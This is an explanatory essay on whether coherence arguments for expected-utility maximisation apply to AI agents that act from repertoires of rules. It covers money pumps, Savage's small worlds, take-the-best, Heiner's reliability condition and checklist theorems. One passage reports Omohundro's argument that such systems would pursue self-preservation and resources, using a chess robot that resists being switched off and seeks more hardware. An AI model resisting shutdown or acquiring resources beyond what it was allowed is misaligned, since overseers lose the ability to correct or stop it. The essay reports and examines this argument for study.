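# Do coherence arguments for utility maximisation apply to AI agents that act from repertoires of rules?

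## What is the coherence argument, and what is an agent that acts from rules?

Coherence arguments are about how a rational agent must choose. They start from the fact that some patterns of choice are self-defeating, because an agent that follows them ends up with less of what it wants and gains nothing in return. The conclusion is that an agent free of such patterns chooses as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and were picking the option with the highest number on average. Economists and philosophers worked out most parts of these arguments between the 1920s and the 1950s, as part of decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. Since 2007, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used them to predict how very capable AI systems will behave, including systems that nobody has built yet.

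The prediction is less obvious for an agent that doesn't choose by weighing outcomes. Many agents, including people, seem to get by with ready-made rules of the form "in this sort of situation, do that". Whether coherence arguments apply to such an agent depends on what the arguments assume.

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

The basic notion is preference. An agent prefers A to B if it ranks A above B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two readings of this. Many economists take a preference to be just a disposition to choose one thing over another, while most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. Discussions of AI tend to need only the economists' reading. The philosopher Adam Bales adopts it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) because he aims to predict what AI systems will do, whether or not they have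 minds. He interprets preferences as facts about how an agent would choose if given the choice.

If an agent can rank a finite list of options from worst to best, with ties allowed but no loops or gaps, we can give each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. This assignment is a utility function. So far the numbers show only the order, so 1, 2, 3 would do as well as 1, 2, 300. To capture how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists use lotteries, which are options that yield one of several outcomes with known probabilities.

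Here is how that works, in the encyclopedia's example. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer them a lottery whose two prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Say that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

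1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The person ranks Bangkok level with the lottery, so Bangkok also gets a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on temperature scales. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences. Utility also differs from money, since a second million pounds may improve a life much less than the first.

But the calculation assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. Why should anyone do that, rather than, say, look only at the worst prize?

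### The theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, filled the gap in 1944 by starting from the agent's preferences. They gave four axioms that an agent's ranking of lotteries must satisfy for expected utility to describe it.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone who cannot rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people live to sixty, and would not call it an exact tie either, breaks this axiom.
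- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion breaks it.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to it as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 note accept a minute chance of death for a small gain, as the axiom would lead one to expect.
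- Independence: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, it keeps that order when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third thing. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should still prefer tea when a coin toss decides whether they get a hot drink or a glass of water.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof requires the agent to have preferences over a very large set of lotteries, which must include every mixture of any two lotteries in it.

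Completeness looks like the least controversial of the four but has caused the most argument. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose a person is choosing between a job as a teacher and a job as a sailor. If they are exactly indifferent, adding £100 to the teacher's salary will make them prefer teaching. If they still have no preference after the £100 is added, they have a preferential gap, meaning neither a preference nor indifference, and completeness fails. A single choice won't reveal the difference, because the person has to pick one of the jobs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem about the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply those data generally have to state a preference between two alternatives and may not answer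 that they are incomparable, so the preferences in the data are complete at least partly because of how the questions are asked.

The lotteries above have known probabilities, but real decisions seldom do. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this by considering acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability function representing its beliefs and a utility function representing its desires. Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity, a relative of independence, and state neutrality, which requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. An agent that prefers £10 to a free hour in dry weather, but prefers the free hour in wet weather, violates state neutrality, unless "a free hour in the rain" counts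 as a separate outcome.

The Dutch book theorem is about beliefs. If the odds at which an agent will bet violate the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a net loss to one side. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is 51 per cent confident that a statement is true and 51 per cent confident that it is false. They will pay $0.51 for each of two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out $1, so they spend $1.02 and are certain to get back only $1. A converse theorem shows that, with some restrictions on the permitted bets, an agent whose betting odds obey the laws of probability cannot be made to lose for certain in this way.

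### What it costs to break an axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a representation theorem. It proves that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some quantity. If an agent violates transitivity, which is one of the axioms, the theorem implies only that no utility function describes the agent. It doesn't show that the agent will lose anything, or that having a utility function is good.

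A dominance argument for an axiom is meant to show that agents who violate it can end up following a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. These arguments usually rely on a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the standard case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using the pizza preferences above. The agent is about to get a mushroom slice. It pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and back to mushroom. It ends up with the same slice it would have had anyway and one penny less. Whatever its pizza preferences, the agent would have done better to refuse every trade, as long as it values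 pennies or anything they can buy.

His case for independence takes more work. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. This is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the French economist who devised it in the early 1950s, and no utility function fits both preferences. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. The first preference means that

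u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀

and the second that

0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second inequality and doubling the result gives 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁, which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns the contradiction into a loss by noting that the second choice is the first with a coin toss before it. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets whichever option from the first choice a switch is set to, and the switch starts at the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, and it will pay a penny to move the switch and have a 45 per cent chance of $5 million instead. If the coin then lands tails, the agent can have $1 million for certain by moving the switch back, so it pays another penny to do that and has spent two pennies to end up with the switch where it started.

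Arguments of this kind assume that someone will offer the agent the right trades in the right order, and that the agent will accept each one. Representation theorems don't need these premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a betting loss is "sure" only if the bets are placed and settled, and that an agent with incoherent odds may never meet a clever bookmaker or may decline to bet.

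Support for the axioms is also uneven. According to Bales, no one has produced a money-pump argument for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will accept no risk of some bad outcome. It will pay a penny to get rid of a 10 per cent risk, a penny for a 1 per cent risk, a penny for a 0.1 per cent risk, and so on without end. This behaviour is strange, but each penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent wants, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there is a good one for AI agents.

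### From the axioms to AI

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build software that could understand and improve itself, applied these ideas to AI. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann's economics describes. In a talk that September, he admitted that it would be hard to show that an AI system with a complicated history must obey some list of axioms (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). He thought it a much stronger argument to show that a system is worse off if it violates them. He therefore recast the axioms as protection against "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view.

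Animals and people keep many of their vulnerabilities because evolution works only on situations that actually come up. Omohundro described a bird that took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would cure birds of this if they lived among shiny bumpers. An AI system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for its weak points before anything had exploited them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that such a system would have a reason to do so, provided the repair did not take too many resources. He thought this held whether the system began as a neural network, a theorem prover or a genetic algorithm.

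Yudkowsky's version, written ten years later, puts less weight on self-improvement. Its core claim is that if an agent isn't wasting things it wants, then we can see its behaviour as fitting probabilities and a utility function. He says his worked cases are illustrations, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument behind them. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that a machine much more capable than we are would still look coherent to us, because we couldn't tell where it acted incoherently. This reply only covers how the machine looks to us, and an adversary as capable as the machine might still see the incoherence.

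Put as premises and a conclusion, in roughly the form that Bales gives it, the coherence argument runs:

1. An agent whose preferences break the axioms is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will satisfy the axioms, and hence will choose as if maximising the expected value of one utility function.

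The money pumps and the Dutch book are meant to support premise 1. The case for premise 2 is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and an agent that loses money by trading in circles is not competent. The representation theorem then shows that an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising a utility function. This form of the argument requires only that the agent's choices fit a utility function, which need not be stored anywhere inside the machine.

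Premise 2 is a forecast about engineering, and people have defended weaker versions of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, calls an entity coherent if it adheres to the axioms of expected utility theory, and concludes that there is only a pressure towards coherence, possibly a very weak one. Grace points out that a vulnerability will change an agent from within only if the agent detects it, the realistic chance of loss is big enough to bother about, the prospect of losing moves the agent towards coherence in particular, and the agent can alter its own preferences. A system could fail any one of these conditions and still be very good at its job.

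The argument appeals to people worried about AI because it yields a prediction about machines that do not exist yet, from almost no information about how they will work. If those machines maximise expected utility, more predictions seem to follow. Omohundro listed four "drives" that he expected in nearly any such system: efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity. His example was a chess-playing robot. If its utility function counts only games won, it will try to stop people switching it off, because it can't win any more games once it is off. It will also try to get more hardware, because that would make it better at chess, even though nobody programmed in either behaviour.

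This last step goes beyond the coherence argument. Bales treats it as a separate premise, which is that knowing an AI system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do. An agent could pass every test of coherence but have a utility function so peculiar that we learn almost nothing from knowing it has one.

The argument is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, offers the coherence theorems as one answer to why agents should maximise expected utility. It also says that the classical picture has a serious drawback because it assumes unlimited computing power. The agent somehow updates its beliefs exactly and then searches an exponentially large space of possible futures.

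### Rules, and a delivery agent

A different kind of agent acts from rules. An example would be software that plans deliveries for a courier firm and can spend the firm's money to save time on each job, for instance by sending the van down a toll road. Its two rules are to pay up to £20 to save an hour on urgent jobs and up to £4 on routine ones. If a toll road saves an hour and costs £12, the van takes it with an urgent parcel and goes the long way round with a routine one.

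A rule here is a disposition to act or choose in a set way when the agent recognises a certain kind of situation. It can be a line of code, but it can also be unwritten, like a habit or something a neural network learned in training. The context is the features of the situation that trigger one rule rather than another. For the delivery agent, it is the word "urgent" or "routine" on the job sheet. The repertoire is the set of rules available to the agent, and the delivery agent has two.

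The agent also needs a selector, which determines which rule acts in a given context. In the delivery agent, the selector is a check of the job sheet. In another agent, it might be a human dispatcher or a learned process that nobody has managed to interpret. The same two rules with a different selector can make a very different agent. For example, if the delivery agent checked the customer's tone of voice instead of the job sheet, its use of toll roads would depend on how the customer spoke.

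An agent's policy is the complete mapping from what it observes to what it does. Here, it specifies which road the van takes for every job, parcel and toll. An agent that looks up rules and an optimiser that calculates expected utilities afresh each morning could have the same policy, in which case someone who watched only the vans could not tell them apart.

Each of the delivery agent's rules, taken alone, fits a simple utility function in which an hour has a fixed price, £20 in one case and £4 in the other. Whether the rules are coherent together depends on whether an hour's delay counts as the same thing in both cases. If it does, the agent values the same thing at two prices. The firm's manager may answer that an hour's delay to a kidney and an hour's delay to a box of printer paper are different things, so they have different prices.

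Decision theorists have debated a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares cars by whatever feature stands out: speed for the first pair, safety for the second, looks for the third. Such a buyer can easily prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, argue that there is no reason why transitivity should hold in such a case. John Broome replies that if the setting changes what the buyer is getting, the description of the option should mention it, and if it doesn't, it should not affect the ranking. The buyer acts from a repertoire of three rules, and whether the buyer's preferences count as intransitive depends heavily on how finely we describe the cars.

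The coherence argument therefore applies to an agent like this only under conditions, some of which belong to the theorems and some to the stories about trades and losses:

- Options described in one fixed way. There has to be a settled answer to whether "an hour saved for £12" is the same option on an urgent job as on a routine one.
- Completeness. The agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent, even where none of its rules covers the comparison.
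- Transitivity. The rankings that different rules produce do not join up into a circle.
- Independence and continuity. The agent treats risks in the regular way that the expected-utility formula requires.
- One ranking across times and contexts. The agent that chooses on Monday's urgent jobs and the agent that chooses on Tuesday's routine ones count as a single agent with a single set of preferences.
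- Exposure to sequences of trades. Somebody, or the ordinary run of events, presents the agent with the choices that would make it lose.
- A shared resource the agent wants more of. Money spent under one rule is money that the other could have used, and the agent would rather have it than not.
- Computation that costs nothing. Working out the coherent choice uses up no time, memory or money that the agent would miss.

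## Why would a capable agent act from rules instead of optimising?

Every real agent needs resources to compute, and Leonard Savage knew that his theory assumed otherwise. In a 1967 draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so the theory requires them to work it out before betting, even if the work costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

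The most familiar reason for acting from rules is that it takes less thinking than optimising. Two less obvious reasons would apply even to an agent with computing power to spare. Under some conditions, a method that ignores most of the available information gives more accurate answers than one that uses all of it, and an agent with fewer options does better than one with more.

### What sets a rule off

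In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice. A satisficing agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Suppose the courier firm's software accepts any route of 40 minutes or less, and the routes it would check are 55, 38 and 31 minutes long, in that order. It picks the 38-minute route and never checks the 31-minute one. Simon gave up on finding the best option because exact calculation is infeasible even in chess, where a full search would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

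Herbert Simon at first thought of satisficing as a makeshift, for people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". Engineers now do it deliberately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers of a machine-learning classifier may maximise its accuracy and only require its false alarms and running time to stay within set limits, because they have no sound way of combining the measures into one number. The economist Reinhard Selten took this further with an agent that has several goals it cannot weigh against each other. The agent has an aspiration level for each goal and adjusts these levels as it learns what is feasible. It ranks one option above another only if that option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so its preferences are incomplete by design.

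In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described firms as following routines, meaning settled ways of pricing, hiring or ordering stock. A firm in their models keeps its routines while profits are acceptable and searches for new ones when they are not. James March and Johan Olsen, who studied political institutions, focused on a person's role. Under what they called the logic of appropriateness, people work out what kind of situation they are in and what someone in their role does in it. A nurse who sees a patient fall goes to help without first comparing the likely results of helping and not helping.

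The economist Viktor Vanberg gives the most general version of the argument in *Rational Choice, Preferences over Actions and Rule-Following Behavior* (2007). Rational choice theory explains each act by the consequences the agent expects from it on that occasion. A rule-follower responds to the type of situation without working out the consequences each time. Vanberg argues that the theory can't account for this by counting the discomfort of breaking a rule as one more consequence, because a person who weighs a bad conscience against a gain has, for the moment, stopped following the rule and gone back to choosing case by case.

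Vanberg (2002), in *Rational Choice vs. Program-based Behavior*, calls the alternative to optimising program-based behaviour, a term he takes from the biologist Ernst Mayr. A program in Mayr's sense is a set of instructions that evolution or learning has stored in an organism. The organism combines these instructions with what it currently senses, and acts. Consequences still matter, but they are the consequences of past behaviour, which have strengthened some programs and weakened others.

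It can be hard to decide which rule should get the credit for a good result. If the van arrives on time on Monday, part of the reason may be a rule about checking the tyres on Sunday, which brought no reward when it was applied. The computer scientist John Holland addressed this with a learning method he named the bucket brigade. Vanberg compares it to a market in which customers pay only the final seller, who pays suppliers, who pay their own suppliers. The last rule in a chain receives the reward and passes part of it back to the rule that made its success possible, which does the same for the rule before it. After many rounds the tyre-checking rule is strong, though the system has never compared one whole plan with another.

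### Take-the-best

Selten and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer call a person's stock of such rules an adaptive toolbox. The tools are heuristics, simple procedures for reaching a judgment from a small part of the information. In 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described one of them, take-the-best, for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. Gigerenzer's *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019) sets it out as a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule.

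Suppose an agent wants to know whether Toulouse or Nice has more inhabitants. It knows three yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each of the ten largest French cities: whether it is the national capital, whether it has a metro, and whether it is the capital of a region. It first needs to know how far to trust each cue. The validity of a cue is

v = C / (C + W)

where C is the number of pairs in which the cue tells the two cities apart and points to the larger one, and W is the number in which it points to the smaller one. Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Lille have metros, while Nice, Nantes, Montpellier, Strasbourg and Bordeaux don't. That makes 25 pairs with a metro on one side only. The city with the metro is larger in 20 of them, and the five failures all involve Lille, so the metro cue has a validity of 0.8. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, because Paris is larger than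 the other nine. Being a regional capital points the right way in 9 pairs out of 16, which is a validity of about 0.56.

The agent then proceeds as follows.

1. Search rule: look at the cues in order of validity. The first is the national capital, and neither city is that.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that tells the two apart. The second cue does, since Toulouse has a metro and Nice has none.
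3. Decision rule: infer that the city with the "yes" is larger. The agent answers Toulouse, which is correct.

It never uses the third cue. It would also wrongly answer that Lille is larger than Nice, and no number of further facts in Nice's favour could change that answer.

Take-the-best looks irrational by the usual standards, because it ignores some valid evidence and how the cues overlap. Gigerenzer adds that some variants of the stopping rule produce circular preferences, and that no utility function can represent choices made one cue at a time. The second claim is too strong for the French cities. With three yes-or-no cues, an agent could weight them 4, 2 and 1, pick the city with the higher total, and always choose as take-the-best does, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. The claim holds when cues vary continuously, as distance and price do.

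### How ignoring information can help

The obvious rival to take-the-best is multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue and adds up the weighted cues. Gigerenzer reports that in tests since the mid-1990s, take-the-best has predicted as accurately as regression or better, and has been competitive with machine-learning methods such as random forests. He reports similar results for other heuristics. In a study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008), experienced managers treated customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. That rule predicted future purchases more accurately than a standard statistical model that had the same information and more.

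To see how this is possible, imagine drawing many different samples, fitting a method to each of them, and using each fit to predict the same quantity. The average squared error of the predictions breaks up into

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average, and noise is variation that no method could predict. Suppose the true value is 100. A crude rule that predicts 97 from every sample has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error, apart from noise, is 9. A flexible method might be right on average but miss by 5 in one direction or the other each time. It would have no bias but a variance of 25, so its error would be nearly three times as large.

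Regression estimates many weights, and when the sample is small, some of those estimates will reflect chance. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, which keeps its variance down. Whether it predicts better than regression depends on how much bias it adds.

Gigerenzer says the rule has no more bias than a linear model with the cues in the same order if any of three conditions holds. The first is that each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones, as with 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. The second is that one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on some cue. The third is that one option's running total of cue values is never behind the other's. For example, an option with cue values 1, 0, 1 has totals of 1, 1, 2, and one with values 0, 1, 1 has totals of 0, 1, 2, so a linear model will also choose the first.

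In 2013, the computer scientist Özgür Şimşek checked how often these conditions hold in 51 data sets from fields including biology, business and medicine. The data sets had between 3 and 21 cues and between 12 and 601 objects, and Şimşek examined every pair of objects in each. In the median data set, at least one condition held for 90 per cent of the pairs. When Şimşek turned numerical cues into yes-or-no ones by splitting them at the median, the figure rose to 97 per cent. These percentages measure how often the two methods agree, not how often either is right. This agreement means that stopping early usually loses little, and that any advantage in accuracy has to come from lower variance.

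This explanation has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula applies to squared errors, and when a judgment is simply right or wrong, bias and variance are multiplied rather than added. The city question has a right or wrong answer, so the sum above is only a guide to it, although the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a more general formula in 2000 that covers both cases. Variance also shrinks as samples grow, and Gigerenzer makes an exception for very large samples. An agent that has learned from an enormous amount of data therefore has less to gain from ignoring some of it.

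Lichtenberg and Şimşek found in 2016 that no simple linear rule, such as counting the cues in an option's favour, predicted well on all the standard data sets they used, though for almost every data set some simple rule did. An agent with a repertoire of rules can therefore perform well only if it selects suitable rules for each problem.

### When an extra option does harm

A perfect optimiser can never lose by having one more option, because it can leave the option alone. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, Heiner argued in 1983 that this fails for agents that make mistakes about when to use what they have. The argument comes down to a short calculation, which the economist Richard Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out. It needs five quantities:

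- p, the chance that the moment is right for the action;
- r, how likely the agent is to act if the moment is right;
- w, how likely it is to act if the moment is wrong;
- g, what it gains by acting at a right moment;
- l, what it loses by acting at a wrong one.

The right moment comes with probability p, and the agent then acts with probability r and gains g, so the expected gain from having the action available is prg. By the same reasoning the expected loss is (1−p)wl. The action is worth having only if

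prg > (1−p)wl

and dividing both sides by pwg gives Heiner's reliability condition:

r/w > (l/g) × (1−p)/p

The left side is the agent's skill at telling the right moments for an action from the wrong ones. The right side is the skill the action requires, which rises when mistakes do more harm and when the right moment is rarer.

Suppose the delivery agent could add a rule for taking a ferry when the bridge is jammed. The ferry saves £10 on a day with a jam and wastes £20 on any other day, and one day in ten has a jam. The condition requires r/w to be above 2 × 9 = 18. An agent that spots 90 per cent of the jams and wrongly sees a jam on 10 per cent of clear days has a ratio of only 9, so it fails the condition even though it seems fairly competent. Over 100 days, it takes the ferry on 9 of the 10 days with jams and gains £90, but it also takes the ferry on 9 of the 90 clear days and loses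 £180. It would do better without the rule unless it could reduce its false alarms to below 5 per cent of clear days.

This explains why a sensible repertoire can leave out actions that would plainly help in rare circumstances. But the better an agent is at recognising situations, the larger the repertoire it can benefit from, so this doesn't support the idea that very capable agents will have few rules. As w falls towards zero, r/w grows without limit, and every action that could bring a gain passes the test.

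Heiner also concluded that uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable, since agents in a changeable environment misjudge more often and cut their repertoires. In a later paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois showed that this is only part of the story. Their model has two possible states of the world, an action suited to each, and a safe action that pays a middling amount in both. Put in terms of the van, either the bridge or the tunnel is clear each morning. Choosing the clear one earns £10 and choosing the other earns nothing, while a slow ring road always earns £6. The average earnings are:

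| Chance that the bridge is the clear one | Chance of reading the traffic correctly | Always take the bridge | Follow the reading | Always take the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | £9 | £8 | £6 |
| 50% | 80% | £5 | £8 | £6 |
| 50% | 50% | £5 | £5 | £6 |

In the first row, the agent does best with a fixed rule because the traffic hardly varies. In the second, it should respond to what it sees. In the third, the traffic varies just as much, but the agent can't read it, so the agent should go back to a fixed rule. This new rule is cruder than "always take the bridge" and suits any morning. Changeable conditions therefore produce rigid behaviour only when they also reduce the agent's ability to tell what is going on. Langlois and Miceli found cases in which that ability declines slowly enough for an agent to stop responding and later start again.

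The agent doesn't have to do these calculations. Langlois notes that agents with too many unreliable options will tend to do worse than their rivals, and may lose resources or start to imitate those rivals. He adds that such stories about selection are "subject to all the usual cautions".

### Small worlds and large ones

Heiner's agent at least knows what can go wrong and how large the loss would be. Savage's theory requires this knowledge to be complete, so the agent must be able to name every state the world might be in and what each of its acts would lead to in each state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A table with six entries, one for each act in each state, covers every case.

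Taken to its limit, the same approach would require a person to consider every possible plan for the rest of their life and pick one today. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; 2nd ed. 1972), Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore applies the theory to small worlds, simplified problems that leave out most possible distinctions.

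Gigerenzer uses the picnic and the chess game to mark the limits of the theory. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no machine can go through them all even though the rules are known exactly. With a picnic, nobody can list everything that might happen. Gigerenzer uses the word "uncertainty" only for the second kind of case, but argues that choices in either kind need not satisfy the axioms. Heuristics can still work in such cases. For example, a politician who wants to visit 50 cities faces about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes, but can always go to the nearest city not yet visited.

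His argument from the number of possibilities is weaker than it seems, because an agent can sometimes find the best route without trying them all. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson did this when they found a provably shortest tour of 49 American cities. His argument about completeness has a similar weakness. He calculates that checking whether someone has a preference between every two of the roughly one billion websites that existed in 2016 would take around 10¹⁸ comparisons. But an agent that scores each website by a formula has complete and transitive preferences without making any of those comparisons. Uncertainty in his sense is the harder problem for the theory, because an agent can't search a list of possibilities it doesn't have, however good its search method is.

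Savage drew the milder conclusion that people cope by shrinking each problem until the theory fits it. Someone deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or no car may treat these as three definite outcomes, although the value of the convertible depends on whether a holiday in the sun goes ahead, and the value of keeping the money depends on illness and inflation. The buyer can ignore these uncertainties for the purpose of this decision. Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a good simplified problem, or "small world", and left the choice to judgment and experience. He also showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that conflict with those the same person would hold about the wider world.

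An agent of the kind Savage describes is fairly similar to one that acts from a repertoire. It recognises a type of problem, chooses a simplified model (a "small world") for it, and calculates within that model. Savage's theory covers the calculation but not how the selector recognises the type of problem. A person who used one small world for buying cars and another for planning holidays could therefore be coherent in each without being coherent across the two.

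### Who says that a rule works?

A defender of expected utility can accept nearly all of this, because calling a heuristic successful requires a standard from outside the heuristic. Take-the-best, for example, does well if we count correct answers. Heiner's condition compares a gain with a loss, so it is an expected-value calculation about which actions to keep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and the statistician I. J. Good were among the first to insist that thinking takes time and effort, yet both kept expected utility as the standard of a rational choice in their early work. The encyclopedia compares this standard to the axioms of arithmetic, which determine the right answer even though they don't describe how children add and nobody would teach from them. On this view, rules are methods for getting close to the best choice with little computation, and later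 work on bounded optimality and resource rationality includes the resources used in computing in the expected-utility calculation.

In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) describe a shopper who prefers item a to b and b to c. The shopper has a long catalogue and little time, so looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue opens with c and closes with b, the shopper takes b, even though a is also in the catalogue. If it opens with a and closes with c, the shopper takes a, even though b is also in the catalogue. An economist who saw only these choices would conclude that the shopper ranks b above a and also a above b. Berg and Gigerenzer see nothing wrong with the shopper. They think we should judge a rule by how well it fits its surroundings and task, and that consistency is no substitute because a person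 can be perfectly consistent in pursuing something ruinous.

However, they defend the shopper by arguing that the shortcut does as well as a full search "for some weighting of time costs" and the expected benefits of reading on. This defence relies on the same kind of standard as the orthodox reply. Both sides therefore agree that a rule needs an outside standard, but they disagree about whether it must be a single scale that covers everything the agent does.

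We can often judge how well a rule works without weighing different goals against each other. We can score guesses about cities by how many are right and deliveries by how much money they make, without deciding how many right guesses are worth a pound. The standard can also belong to someone else, such as the agent's developer, and the agent may contain nothing that corresponds to it. But Gigerenzer wants heuristics to be accurate, be fast and use little information, and these goals can conflict. A rule that is quicker than another and just as accurate is better however we weigh speed against accuracy, but if it is slightly less accurate, we can't choose between them without deciding how much accuracy we would give up to save a minute.

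## Is a set of rules already a utility function in disguise?

A rule can settle a trade-off that nobody has written down. The delivery agent's £20 limit on urgent jobs acts as a price for an hour, even though the agent never works out what an hour is worth. If every repertoire worked like this, rules would be one way of maximising a utility function, and the coherence argument would already cover them, since it only requires an agent's choices to fit such a function. Some repertoires do work like this, others don't, and for many the answer depends on what we count as the same option.

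### Checklists

A used-car buyer looks first for cars under a maximum price, then for ones with a manual gearbox, then for sports cars, then for Italian ones. At each step, the buyer rules out the remaining cars that lack the property, unless they all lack it. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, call such a list a checklist. They prove that anyone who chooses by a checklist is maximising a utility function, even without knowing it.

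Their proof constructs the function by giving an option a score of 1/3 for having the first property, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third, and so on. These scores work like the weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the French cities, so later properties can never outweigh an earlier one. Suppose the delivery agent's checklist for routes is "arrives by the deadline", "has no toll" and "avoids the city centre". A toll road through the centre that gets there on time scores 1/3, or 9/27. A free route around the centre that gets there late scores 1/9 + 1/27, or 4/27. The agent therefore takes the toll road, as the checklist requires.

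A checklist can also be very short. One yes-or-no property sorts options into two levels, two properties sort them into four, and each further property doubles the number. Twenty properties give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 levels, so an agent that ranks its options on a million levels needs only twenty questions. For eight options, numbered from 1 for the worst to 8 for the best, three properties are enough:

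1. The option is 5, 6, 7 or 8.
2. The option is 3, 4, 7 or 8.
3. The option is 2, 4, 6 or 8.

If the agent is choosing among 3, 5 and 6, it drops 3 at the first step. Neither 5 nor 6 has the second property, so both stay in, and the third step leaves 6, the best of the three. Two properties would not be enough to distinguish all eight options, because they allow only four combinations.

Gigerenzer presents heuristics of this kind as an alternative to maximising utility, but Mandler and colleagues conclude that checklists are "a fast and frugal way to maximize utility". They also show the converse, that anyone who maximises a utility function over finite sets of options could use a checklist instead, if its items may include properties such as "has a utility of at least 7". But nobody could write down that item without first knowing the utility function, so the converse is less impressive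 than it sounds.

The theorem requires the properties to stay the same from one choice to the next. A shopper who looks first for cameras on the top shelf, then for ones between $225 and $250, then for black ones, could buy different cameras from two shops with identical stock, because the shops may shelve them differently. No ranking of cameras would fit those choices. The same is true of the shopper who reads only the first and last items in a catalogue.

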